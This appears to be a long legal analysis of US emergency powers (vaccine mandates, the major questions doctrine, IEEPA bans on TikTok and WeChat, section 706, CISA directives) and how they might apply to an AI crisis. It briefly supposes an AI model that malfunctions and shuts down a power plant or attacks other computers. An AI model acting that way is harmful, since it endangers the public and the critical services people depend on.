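On 9 September 2021 President Biden announced that large employers would have to get their workers vaccinated or tested. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety at work, published the rule 57 days later, on 5 November. OSHA issued it under 29 U.S.C. 655(c)(1), which allows emergency standards that take effect on publication, without public comment, and last six months. To use this power, OSHA must determine that employees face "grave danger" from harmful substances or agents or from "new hazards", and that the standard is necessary to protect them.

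OSHA had issued nine emergency standards before the pandemic. Opponents challenged six of them in court, and only one of those six survived in full.

The new standard covered about 84 million workers, at almost every employer with at least 100 workers. Employers could let workers wear a mask and take a weekly test instead of getting vaccinated. One federal appeals court suspended the standard the day after OSHA published it, and another lifted the suspension on 17 December. On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court suspended it again, by six votes to three, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor*. OSHA withdrew the standard later that month.

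The majority held that the statute covers occupational hazards, and that COVID-19 is not one in most jobs because people also catch it at home, in schools and at sporting events. OSHA had never adopted a public health rule this broad in its half century. The Court said OSHA could still write narrower rules, such as for researchers who handle the virus or for unusually crowded workplaces.

The government estimated that the standard would save over 6,500 lives and prevent more than 250,000 hospitalizations in six months, while the employers and states predicted billions of dollars in costs. The Court declined to weigh the benefits against the costs because it regarded that as a job for elected officials. These two rulings suggest that if judges think an agency lacked the power to issue an order, they will block it even when there is evidence that an AI model is very dangerous. Such evidence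 would normally count against a developer asking for an injunction.

### The health-worker rule that survived

Also on 5 November, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued an interim final rule requiring many hospitals, nursing homes and other health facilities to have their staff vaccinated. It allowed medical and religious exemptions. A facility that refused could lose its funding from Medicare and Medicaid, the federal health insurance programmes for elderly, disabled and poor Americans. For hospitals, HHS relied on 42 U.S.C. 1395x(e)(9), which lets it set requirements it "finds necessary in the interest of the health and safety" of patients. Similar provisions covered most of the other facilities.

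District courts in Missouri and Louisiana suspended the rule on 29 and 30 November. Their injunctions together covered the whole country until 15 December, when an appeals court limited the Louisiana injunction to the states that had sued. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, the two injunctions covered roughly half the states, according to Townhall. The Court lifted both on 13 January, by five votes to four, in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022). It held that the rule "fits neatly" within the statute. HHS had long required facilities to run infection-control programmes, and Missouri's lawyer conceded that HHS could make hospital staff wear gloves and wash their hands in a prescribed way.

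The Court also accepted that HHS had good cause to skip public comment. Officials had found that a rule in force before the winter flu season would reduce infections and deaths, and the majority considered this specific enough. It did not treat the two months HHS spent writing the 73-page rule as a reason to reject good cause. HHS also did not have to consult state agencies beforehand or analyse the effects on small rural hospitals.

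Justice Samuel Alito objected that vaccines had been widely available for ten months before the rule, and that the rule gave facilities another month to begin complying. He warned that agencies could now "regulate first and listen later". Officials dealing with AI could use the majority's reasoning if they knew when the harm was likely to come, for instance because a developer had announced the release date of a dangerous model.

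The table shows how long each measure was in force before it expired or the Supreme Court ruled on it.

| Measure | In effect from | Outcome | Days in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC's first eviction ban | 4 September 2020 | Expired 31 July 2021 | 330 |
| CDC's second eviction ban | 3 August 2021 | Blocked 26 August 2021 | 23 |
| OSHA's workplace standard | 5 November 2021 | Blocked 13 January 2022 | 28 of 69 |
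| HHS's health-worker rule | 5 November 2021 | Upheld for the time being 13 January 2022 | About 54 of 69 in some states, about 25 in others |

The CDC prohibited evictions for 353 days, 31 of them under an extension that Congress passed. The ban continued for most of the 113 days between the first judgment against it and the Supreme Court's ruling. A court suspended OSHA's standard after one day. How long an unlawful emergency measure stays in force depends heavily on which judges hear the first request to suspend it.

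### Why the Court treated the two vaccine rules differently

Only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in the majority in both vaccine cases, so the different outcomes depended on what persuaded them. Neither agency had ever imposed a vaccine mandate, so novelty can't explain the difference. The Court held this against OSHA but excused HHS, which had "never had to address an infection problem of this scale and scope before". The number of people affected doesn't fully explain the difference either, since the health-worker rule covered about 10 million workers.

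The most important difference was probably how closely each rule fit the agency's usual work. Keeping patients from catching infections in hospital is a routine part of running Medicare. OSHA could say that it protected workers from disease, but not that COVID-19 came from their work. Vaccination was also already normal in the industry that the HHS rule covered, since many states required health workers to be immunized against diseases such as hepatitis B and measles. Medical organizations overwhelmingly supported the HHS rule. OSHA's standard, by contrast, applied the same requirements across many industries, to lifeguards as well as meatpackers.

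HHS also made vaccination a condition of federal funding, so a facility could in principle refuse the requirement and give up the money. The four dissenters thought facilities had no real choice and that the government had effectively mandated vaccination. They had a point, because many hospitals could not manage without Medicare.

### The doctrine in general form

In June 2022, the Supreme Court stated the principle behind these cases more generally in *West Virginia v. EPA*. The case concerned a 2015 plan by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to reduce carbon dioxide from power plants. The EPA had previously set limits that a plant could meet by running more cleanly. The 2015 limits were too strict for a coal plant to meet with any equipment, so the industry would have had to shift production to gas, wind and solar power. The EPA based the plan on section 111(d) of the Clean Air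 Act, a little-used provision whose text arguably allowed it.

The Court held that in "extraordinary cases" an agency needs "clear congressional authorization", not just a plausible reading of the text. It considered this case extraordinary for several reasons. The EPA had found a large new power in an old and minor provision. The plan changed the kind of regulation, affected a significant part of the economy and required expertise in managing the electricity grid that the agency lacked. Congress had also considered and rejected similar programmes. In a footnote, the Court doubted that the EPA could order coal plants to "effectively cease to exist".

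The Court did not say how many of these facts an agency's opponent must prove, or how large a measure has to be. The Cato Institute essay *West Virginia v. EPA: Some Answers about Major Questions* criticizes the opinion for giving lower courts little guidance. Lawyers advising on an AI order would therefore have to argue by comparison with earlier cases.

The Court applied the doctrine to an emergency statute in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). The HEROES Act lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" student-aid rules during a national emergency. Citing the pandemic, the Secretary used it to cancel about $430 billion in debt owed by 43 million borrowers. The government argued that Congress had left the power vague so that he could respond to unforeseen emergencies, and that the doctrine shouldn't apply to benefits anyway. The Court rejected both arguments. It held that "modify" allows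 only modest changes, and noted that the programme's economic impact was about ten times the impact it had found significant in the eviction case. An emergency purpose alone therefore doesn't exempt the DPA or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) from the doctrine.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined this opinion but explained the doctrine differently. Heritage Foundation's *In Student Loan Decision, Supreme Court Affirms President’s Power Has Limits* recounts her example. A parent tells a babysitter to make sure the children have fun, and the babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days. The instruction literally covers the trip, but nobody would think the parent meant to allow it. On this view, the doctrine is a way of interpreting what Congress said, and other evidence of its intentions could make up for vague words. This approach is more favorable to the government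 than requiring explicit authorization.

### What agencies lost in 2024

For forty years after the *Chevron* case, courts accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and courts now interpret statutes for themselves, according to a summary on the reference site PolicyRisk.

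This affects even small orders that raise no major question. For example, Commerce might claim that its power to allocate "facilities" under the DPA lets it order a laboratory to leave its computers idle. Before 2024, it could have argued that the word was ambiguous and that its reading was reasonable. Now it has to convince the judge that its reading is the best one. If the order also raises a major question, even the best reading may not be enough unless Congress clearly authorized such an order.

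Congress can still leave a decision to an agency's discretion, within limits that the courts set, and judges still generally defer to an agency's findings of fact. The Commerce Department would therefore get more deference on whether a model can write working cyberattacks than on whether a statute authorizes the department to respond.

### The dissents' answer

In the eviction and workplace cases, the dissenting justices argued that Congress writes emergency powers in broad words because it can't foresee the emergency. In the OSHA case, Justices Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan pointed out that the lawmakers of 1970 had not mentioned COVID-19 because they "could not predict the future". But those lawmakers had told the agency to act against new hazards, and the justices considered the virus plainly new and dangerous. They also argued that if OSHA's response was unusually broad,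 it was because the problem was too.

Breyer made a similar argument about evictions. The statute undisputedly lets the CDC quarantine people, which restricts them more than an eviction ban restricts landlords. Health officials had also restricted evictions before, as when New York's health department forbade landlords to remove sick tenants without its permission during a 1920 influenza outbreak. And in December 2020 Congress had extended the CDC's ban for a month, in a law that named section 361. Kagan (2023) returned to the argument in her dissent on student debt in *Biden v. Nebraska*, noting that Congress had passed the HEROES Act to help borrowers when a national emergency struck.

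Justice Neil Gorsuch replied in the OSHA case that courts that respected the limits on executive power only in calm times would invite endless emergencies. He added that if the statute gave OSHA such wide discretion, it would probably be unconstitutional, because Congress may not hand over its power to make laws. A future AI statute that let an agency do whatever an emergency required would face the same objection.

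The majority had a good practical answer in these cases because Congress had had time to act. By January 2022 the pandemic had lasted almost two years, and Congress had passed several major laws about it without authorizing a vaccine mandate. In the eviction case, Congress had several weeks' warning that the ban would expire. That answer would be much weaker four days into an AI crisis, when lawmakers might not yet know which model was responsible. The dissents' argument is strongest in those first days, though the majority opinions don't provide a grace period.

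### A 60-day pause on large training runs

Suppose that attackers use AI to disable several hospitals, and Commerce orders every developer in the United States to pause training runs of more than 10^26 operations for 60 days. Its best statutory basis is probably the DPA's power to allocate facilities. For a rough idea of the cost, assume that 15 developers each have to idle 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour:

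Chips idled = 15 × 100,000 = 1.5 million

Cost = 1.5 million × 24 × 60 × $2 = $4.32 billion

That is less than a tenth of the rental aid in the eviction case. If each developer had to idle a million chips, the cost would be $43.2 billion, close to the amount of that aid. The developers could reduce their losses by using the chips to serve customers, but a two-month delay might cost them more in lost sales than the idle chips would. Whatever the cost, whether the government may halt AI development is a question of great political significance.

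Other facts suggest that the pause raises a major question. It would turn a law about industrial production into one about the safety of research. A developer would also cite the footnote about coal plants to argue that a power to direct an activity doesn't include a power to stop it. Commerce could reply that its testing body, CAISI, gives it relevant expertise, which the EPA lacked for the electricity grid. That would help Commerce, but a court would probably still strike the order down.

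The order might nevertheless last the full 60 days. Even the steel case took 55 days to reach a Supreme Court decision, and Kavanaugh's vote in June 2021 shows that a judge may tolerate an unlawful measure that is about to expire. Commerce could not count on this, since OSHA's standard lasted one day. If Commerce renewed the pause, it would also lose the benefit of the approaching end date, as the CDC did.

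If Commerce ordered a single developer to pause one training run after tests had linked an earlier version of the model to the attack, the economic effects would be much smaller than those of a broader order. The order would also act directly on the source of the danger, as the older measures in the CDC's statute do. A court might well decide that it does not raise a major question. But the government would still have to show that the best reading of the DPA lets it stop the run, and the Act's rule against placing a disproportionate burden on one company would count against the government.

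**Federal contractors only.** Agencies could instead make the pause a condition of selling AI to the government. This would resemble the rule in *Biden v. Missouri*, especially if the condition covers models the government intends to buy and officials need the time to test them. A pause on all of a contractor's training would be less connected to the purchase. Several appeals courts refused to let the Biden administration use procurement law to impose a vaccine mandate on contractors, though one allowed it. The condition might also achieve little, because a developer, unlike a hospital that depends on Medicare, could give up a $200 million contract to avoid losing two months to its competitors.

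Commerce's position would be strongest if the order covered only training runs for foreign customers. After declaring a national emergency, the President could use IEEPA to regulate transactions with a foreign link, though the Supreme Court has held that it doesn't allow him to impose tariffs. An order under export law would be harder to challenge because the usual grounds of judicial review don't apply, but Commerce would have to explain what the training run exports. Blocking a foreign customer's transaction is also much closer to the traditional use of these statutes than pausing domestic research is. If the government stretched the link to cover any laboratory with a foreign investor or employee, the order would again reach almost the whole industry, and the developers could raise the major questions doctrine again. If the order covered only real foreign customers, it wouldn't stop an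 American laboratory from training a model for its own use.

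## National emergency orders against apps and foreign technology

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the main statute behind American economic sanctions. In August 2020 President Trump used it against TikTok and WeChat, two Chinese apps with millions of American users, but federal judges suspended the bans before any part took effect. A ban on a foreign chatbot would raise many of the same legal questions.

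### What the Act allows

The U.S. *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977) requires the President to declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy before using its powers. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The President can use the powers only to deal with that threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration.

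The President may then investigate, block during an investigation, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or a foreign national has "any interest". In 2001, Congress added the power to block transactions during an investigation. This lets the government freeze property before it has established the facts, which could help in the first days of a crisis. The President can also require anyone to provide records and sworn reports about such transactions.

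A person who wilfully violates an order under the Act faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The civil penalty is the greater of twice the value of the transaction or $250,000, which inflation adjustments have since raised. Companies that comply in good faith cannot be sued for doing so, so a cloud provider that cut off a customer under an order would not owe that customer damages.

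The Act also bars the President from regulating or prohibiting, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added the exemption for informational materials in 1988, after the government had seized magazines from embargoed countries. In 1994 it extended the exemption to every format, and the Act's examples now include films, photographs, news wire feeds and CD-ROMs. The exemption doesn't cover exports that the government already controls under certain other laws, for instance to stop the spread of weapons. The Commerce Department might therefore be able to remove an AI model from the exemption by first imposing such a control on it.

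### The orders of August 2020

Trump signed separate orders on TikTok and WeChat on 6 August 2020. Both relied on the national emergency he had declared in May 2019 over communications technology from companies that foreign adversaries control. He argued that the apps collected vast amounts of data about Americans, which the Chinese Communist Party might obtain, and that the party could use the apps for censorship and disinformation.

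The orders prohibited transactions with the apps' owners, ByteDance and Tencent, starting 45 days later, but left the Commerce Secretary to decide which transactions to ban. He published his lists on 18 September, two days before the deadline. WeChat users had sued in August, so they had to argue against the ban for four weeks before anyone knew which transactions it would cover.

Both lists barred other companies from providing services that the apps needed, but neither made it illegal to use the apps. The TikTok list barred app stores from distributing the app or its updates after 27 September, and barred companies from hosting it or carrying its traffic from 12 November. Commerce staggered the dates because ByteDance was negotiating a sale of TikTok's American business, which Trump had ordered separately under a law on foreign investment. The WeChat ban would have ended downloads, hosting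 and payments together on 20 September.

### How the courts stopped the bans

Users and companies challenged the bans in three federal district courts. The cases were *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020) in San Francisco, *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020) in Washington and *Marland v. Trump* (2020) in Philadelphia.

| Date of injunction | Case | Who sued | What the court suspended | Days since the orders |
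|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2020 | *WeChat Users Alliance* | Users | The WeChat ban | 44 |
| 27 September 2020 | *TikTok* | The company | TikTok's removal from app stores | 52 |
| 30 October 2020 | *Marland* | Three TikTok creators | All five TikTok prohibitions | 85 |
| 7 December 2020 | *TikTok* | The company | All five TikTok prohibitions | 123 |

The court decided the WeChat case on First Amendment grounds. WeChat had about 19 million regular users in the United States, many of whom spoke little English or had relatives in China, where the government blocks most Western apps. One plaintiff ran a mental health charity that counselled more than 400 people through the app. The court found serious questions about whether the ban amounted to censorship. The government had shown that China's activities raised significant security concerns, but had offered little evidence that banning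 the app for everyone would address them. The government also had alternatives to a full ban, such as barring WeChat from government devices.

"Serious questions" is an easier standard to meet than a likelihood of winning. Federal courts on the West Coast accept it if the balance of hardships tips sharply towards the plaintiff, but the court in Washington, D.C. applied the stricter test. An AI developer in San Francisco would therefore have good reason to sue in its local federal court.

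In Washington, Judge Carl Nichols heard TikTok's case on 27 September and ruled the same day, hours before the app-store ban was due to begin. The government argued that the ban regulated only dealings between businesses. Nichols replied that its purpose and effect were to reduce the number of American users to zero, which indirectly regulated the videos, photographs and news they exchanged with people abroad. He concluded that the ban probably exceeded the President's power under the Act.

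The three creators eventually got the same result. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TikTok Creators Win Injunction Halting Trump Administration TikTok Ban* (2021), the Philadelphia court refused them a restraining order on 26 September because they had not shown that they faced irreparable harm, but granted an injunction a month later. It held that a rule can regulate informational materials through its effects even if it never mentions them, and that this one would cut off over 100 million Americans from each other and from 600 million users abroad.

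Nichols's second opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, on 7 December 2020, used a narrower test. He asked what the government was trying to control. He found from the government's own documents that Commerce wanted to stop propaganda from reaching Americans and data from reaching China, and that it defined the data to include text, images, video and audio. On appeal, the government argued that it was concerned with metadata and not with what people communicated, according to ASIL's *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*. Nichols also found that Commerce had probably violated the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) by failing to consider alternatives, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Another Court Loss for President’s TikTok Ban, Questions Loom About the Future*.

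Under Nichols's test, an official drafting an order against a foreign chatbot could leave out any mention of propaganda and describe the danger as the model's ability to write cyberattacks. That wording wouldn't help much under the Philadelphia court's test if the order still stopped millions of people from exchanging information.

No appeals court settled the disagreement. President Biden revoked both orders in June 2021 and told Commerce to assess foreign apps by general criteria instead.

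### The TikTok statute of 2024

In April 2024 Congress did what Trump had attempted, passing a law that made it illegal to distribute or host TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it within 270 days, by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law as applied to TikTok on 17 January, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, but accepted Congress's concern that China could obtain data about 170 million American users.

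The 2020 order failed despite the concern about data, because IEEPA's exemption limits the President even when his reasons are good. That limit does not bind Congress, which had also given ByteDance a way to keep TikTok running under another owner.

The courts upheld the statute, but the executive chose not to enforce it. TikTok went offline for less than a day. On 20 January Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he repeatedly renewed that instruction. The law let a President grant a single 90-day extension if he certified progress towards a sale. Trump did not claim to meet those conditions in his first order.

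Companies risked a penalty of up to $5,000 per user, or as much as $850 billion for 170 million users. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores until February 2025, when the Attorney General assured them that they would face no liability. A group of mostly American investors took over the business in January 2026, a year after the deadline. Although an executive order can't repeal a statute, it had almost the same effect during that year.

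### The 2019 order and the Kaspersky ban

The emergency that Trump declared in May 2019 through Executive Order 13873 is still in force. The order also created a lasting system for reviewing foreign technology. It lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information and communications technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct, if the transactions pose an undue risk to American networks or an unacceptable risk to national security. Commerce can also allow a transaction under conditions that reduce the risk.

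Commerce took 20 months to issue rules for these reviews, in January 2021. Under the rules, Commerce first sends the company an initial decision, and the company has 30 days to respond. Commerce should finish a review within 180 days of starting it but can extend the deadline.

The Commerce Department issued its first ban under the system on 20 June 2024, more than five years after the order. The ban covered antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. Antivirus software has deep access to the computers it protects, and Commerce concluded that Russia could force Kaspersky to use this access to steal data or install malicious code. Kaspersky had offered to accept safeguards, but Commerce considered them inadequate.

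Kaspersky had to stop new sales on 20 July and updates on 29 September, a little over three months after the announcement. Existing users could legally keep using the software, though antivirus software soon loses most of its value without updates. The company closed its American business, and no court suspended the ban.

Commerce had heard Kaspersky's side and considered alternatives, so it avoided one of the defects of the TikTok ban. Kaspersky's antivirus software also fell less clearly within the exemption for informational materials, because people install it to protect their computers, whereas they open TikTok to watch each other's videos. A ban on an AI system that worked mostly as an agent, running commands on a customer's machine, would resemble the Kaspersky case. A ban on a chatbot that people consult for information would be closer to the TikTok case.

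Much of the five years went into setting up the system, so a ban on a foreign AI company would probably take less time now, though still months under the normal procedure. The President could act faster by issuing his own order, but the 2020 cases show that a hurried order can do badly in court.

### The tariff decision of 2026

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act doesn't authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in the Act. The Court replied that a tariff is a tax, that none of the Act's nine verbs covers raising revenue, and that no earlier President had found this power in it.

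Three of the six justices, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, applied the major questions doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. The refusal to make an exception therefore had only three votes, although a majority had rejected a similar argument in the student-debt case three years earlier.

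The decision leaves the Act's traditional uses intact. The majority listed blocking imports and prohibiting transactions among the actions the Act's verbs allow, and declined to define the full extent of the power over imports. The dissent, quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, claimed that nobody in the case disputed the President's power to impose "quotas or even total embargoes". A ban on dealings with a foreign AI developer would rest on the word "prohibit". A President who charged foreign customers a fee for using American models would have a much weaker case. So would one who used "regulate" to justify a general licensing system for AI research, because he would be claiming a vast power that no predecessor had used.

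The tariffs lasted far longer than the app bans. The trade court ruled against them on 28 May 2025, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that courts paused the rulings during the appeals. Importers kept paying the tariffs for almost nine more months.

### How IEEPA would apply to AI

If a Chinese company's model helped attackers break into American hospitals, the President could within days forbid American companies to host the model or sell access to it. The threat and the developer's property would both be foreign, and the 2019 emergency probably already covers the technology. The developer and its users would invoke the exemption for informational materials, since a chatbot's answers are text. The government might cite a Treasury regulation that excludes materials "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, because an answer doesn't exist until a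 user asks for it. But Judge Nichols rejected the government's use of that regulation to justify the TikTok ban. The exemption for personal communications would be a weaker defence, because a model isn't a person.

If the developer has published the model's weights, they are arguably informational materials too, like the contents of a CD-ROM. An order also couldn't recall copies already downloaded, just as an export letter couldn't.

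Emergency orders are harder to apply to an American model that foreigners misuse. Harvard Law Review's essay on the Anthropic letter considers IEEPA as an alternative to export controls. The Act covers more kinds of transaction, and sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services. But the essay calls IEEPA an "even shakier" basis, partly because it exempts informational materials and export law does not. The 2019 order also fits poorly, since it concerns foreign technology coming into the United States.

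The national emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks would fit better. Under it, the Treasury can put foreign hackers on its sanctions list, which bars American companies from providing them with services. A listing takes effect at once and would be relatively safe in court. It would require a developer to cut off the listed people, while everyone else could keep using the model. It would not work against attackers whom nobody has identified.

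If an American laboratory's model malfunctions and shuts down an American power plant, IEEPA almost certainly doesn't apply. The government might argue that the laboratory has foreign shareholders, since courts in sanctions cases have read "any interest" in property broadly. But that would satisfy only the Act's requirement of a foreign interest in property. The Act also requires that the threat come substantially from abroad, and a foreign shareholder with a small stake in the laboratory wouldn't have caused the accident.

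In the first days of an AI crisis, officials may not know whether it is an accident or a foreign attack. A President who suspected an attack could declare an emergency and block foreign-owned property during the investigation. Judges rarely second-guess such a declaration, and the government can show them classified evidence in private. But if investigators traced the failure to a programming mistake in California, the President would have no lawful reason to keep the measures in force.

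### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) lets the President close communications facilities, remove their equipment or put them under government control, even if the property has no foreign link. The government must compensate the owners if it uses or controls the facilities.

The conditions for using the power depend on the type of facility. For radio stations, the President can proclaim a war, a threat of war, a "state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency", or a need to preserve American neutrality. Congress added a power over wire communication in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. To use it, the President must proclaim a war or a threat of war involving the United States, and the power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does. For both types of facility, he must also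 consider the measure necessary for national security or defence.

A domestic AI accident could meet the conditions for closing radio stations, which might include mobile phone masts, but not for closing wired facilities, such as the fibre-optic cables that data centres mostly depend on. To close those, a President would have to proclaim a threat of war, which would be plausible after an attack by a foreign state but far-fetched after a software failure.

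Lawyers disagree about whether the wire power extends to the internet. The Act defines wire communication as sending signals "by aid of wire, cable, or other like connection", and includes the incidental equipment and services. Internet cables and switching centres seem to fit this definition. In 2010, supporters of a Senate cybersecurity bill argued that section 706 already gave the President sweeping power over communications networks, and that their bill's power was narrower. Members of both parties introduced a bill in 2020 to take away what they called an internet kill switch, but Congress didn't pass it.

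Opponents of a broad reading reply that Congress wrote section 706's wire provision for telephone and telegraph companies. They could also invoke the major questions doctrine, because closing the internet would affect nearly every business in the country. The government would answer that the statute expressly allows the President to close "any facility or station for wire communication". No President has used section 706 to close any part of the internet, and no court has decided whether the statute allows it.

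The legal case for using emergency powers against data centres is weaker than the case for using them against cables. A data centre that trains a model mainly does calculations, and sending signals is a small part of its work. The government could argue that a data centre answering customers' prompts exists to receive and deliver communications, but that argument would also cover almost any office with a server.

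After proclaiming a threat of war, the President might avoid the problem by closing the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world. The cables are much easier to describe as communications facilities. The model could keep running inside the building, but it could no longer reach its users or attack other computers through those cables. Every other customer of the data centre, possibly including a hospital that keeps its records there, would also lose its connection.

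## Emergency directives for federal computer systems

The federal government can disconnect its own computers within hours, whereas the President would have to proclaim a threat of war to close a private data centre's cables. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of the Department of Homeland Security that protects the networks of federal civilian agencies, can order the disconnection. CISA is separate from CAISI, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. CISA has mostly used this power against spies and flaws in ordinary software, but it could also use it against an AI product that agencies have installed.

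### What CISA can order

The power to issue emergency directives comes from 44 U.S.C. 3553 (govinfo, *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*). It applies when a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or incident poses a "substantial threat" to an agency's information security. CISA can tell the head of the agency to take "any lawful action" on a system that holds agency information, even if a contractor runs the system. CISA doesn't have to wait for an attack. In August 2025 it ordered agencies to fix a flaw in Microsoft's email server software, although it knew of nobody exploiting the flaw.

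CISA must state its reasons for a directive and how long the directive will last, and it must use the least intrusive means. It has no authority over national security systems or the critical systems of the military and the intelligence agencies, which the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence oversee. Private companies don't have to follow a directive unless a contract with an agency requires it.

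A binding operational directive covers the same agencies, but CISA uses it mainly for standing rules. govinfo's *Definitions* shows that a suspected "risk" is enough to justify one, even if it isn't substantial. Deadlines can be long, as in a February 2026 directive that gave agencies 12 to 18 months to replace network devices that no longer receive security updates, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026).

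A standing rule can also create urgent deadlines. Binding Operational Directive 22-01, issued in November 2021, required agencies to fix any flaw listed in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities by the date given in its entry. CISA could therefore set a new deadline for every civilian agency by adding an entry to the catalogue.

### Three emergencies

**SolarWinds.** In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that Russian spies had hidden a backdoor in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that many agencies used to monitor their networks. CISA issued *ED 21-01* on the night of Sunday 13 December. The directive required all agencies to disconnect Orion or power it down immediately, though those with trained staff had to copy the memory of affected machines first. By noon on Monday all agencies had to report any signs of the intruders, and their chief information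 officers had to attest that Orion was off.

Five days later CISA established that only some versions contained the backdoor, so some agencies had disconnected clean software. That mistake was reasonable on the first night, when disconnection was the only known remedy. The directive also came late, because SolarWinds had been distributing the infected updates since March, and disconnecting Orion didn't remove intruders who had already moved elsewhere in a network. GAO found in January 2022 that agencies had preserved data to varying degrees, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. CISA didn't close the directive until January 2026, although the statute requires directives to last for as short a time as practicable.

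A year later, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free software component used in a vast number of products. CISA added the flaw to the catalogue on 10 December 2021 and gave federal agencies until 24 December to patch it, according to Vumetric's *CISA orders federal agencies to patch Log4Shell by December 24th* (2021). CISA's emergency directive of 17 December brought the deadline forward by only one day, to 5 p.m. on 23 December.

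CISA's *Emergency Directive 22-02 Mitigate Apache Log4j Vulnerability* (2021) explains that the catalogue entry wasn't enough because agencies depended on each vendor to update its own product, and many vendors hadn't done so. The directive required agencies to list every system that accepted data from the internet, check its software against a public database, and then patch it, apply a workaround or remove it. Agencies also had to assume that hackers had already broken into affected systems, and to report their findings by 28 December.

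CISA closed the Log4j directive after 112 days and moved the remaining work to the standing rule. At least one agency had left a server unpatched. In November 2022, CISA and the FBI disclosed that hackers working for the Iranian government had used the flaw to enter a civilian agency's network as early as February, about two months after the deadline.

**Cisco firewalls.** On 25 September 2025 CISA issued *ED 25-03*, which ordered agencies to respond to an attack on Cisco firewalls. Agencies had until 11:59 p.m. the next day to submit memory copies from internet-facing devices and install Cisco's updates. They had to disconnect compromised devices at once and submit a full inventory by 2 October. The decision to act took months, however. The Record reports that Cisco had been investigating the attacks with government agencies in May.

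On 12 November, 48 days after the directive, CISA announced that some agencies had marked devices as "patched" after installing a version that was still vulnerable. SecurityWeek reported that some couldn't find the right version. GAO had warned in February 2020 that Homeland Security didn't consistently verify what agencies reported under its directives. CISA did check this time, but hackers had almost seven weeks to exploit the mistakes. CISA later revised the directive, and cloud providers had to report on it again in April 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use.

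### The June 2026 order and what followed

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI that covered government reviews of new models and gave CISA 30 days to issue directives or guidance. According to Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026), CISA had to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems and expand programmes for AI-based defensive tools. It also had to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities get access to these tools, including some frontier models.

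CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 eight days later. Agencies now have three days to fix a flaw that meets at least three of four criteria:

- The vulnerable software is connected to the internet.
- The flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.
- An attacker can automate the exploit.
- The exploit gives the attacker control of the system.

Deadlines previously averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). CISA studied one agency and found that 1 percent of its flaws would need a fix within three days, while more than 60 percent could wait for the next system update. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet the three-day deadline. CISA gave agencies 180 days, until 7 December, to begin using the new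 process.

CISA applied the directive in October to PHP, a programming language behind many websites. PHP's developers published fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*, a researcher had found one of them with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. CISA at first only urged organizations to patch. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that CISA added the flaws to the catalogue on 26 October and gave agencies until 29 October to patch them. Sample code that attackers could adapt was already circulating on 21 October, eight days before the binding deadline. Many agencies also had to ask contractors which of their applications contained PHP.

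This directive protects agencies from attackers who use AI but doesn't regulate the AI products that agencies use. Federal News Network had expected a directive on securing large language models within days of the June order, but CISA does not appear to have issued one by early December 2026. In October CISA and the National Security Agency published guidance for frontier developers on sandboxes, the closed environments in which they test models, but Johnson (2026) notes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that it is voluntary. On 30 November CISA disclosed that it had responded to "numerous incidents", some at federal agencies, in which attackers used AI agents. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) offers only advice, perhaps because these agents use familiar methods and exploit familiar flaws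 that existing directives already cover.

### An AI agent in forty agencies

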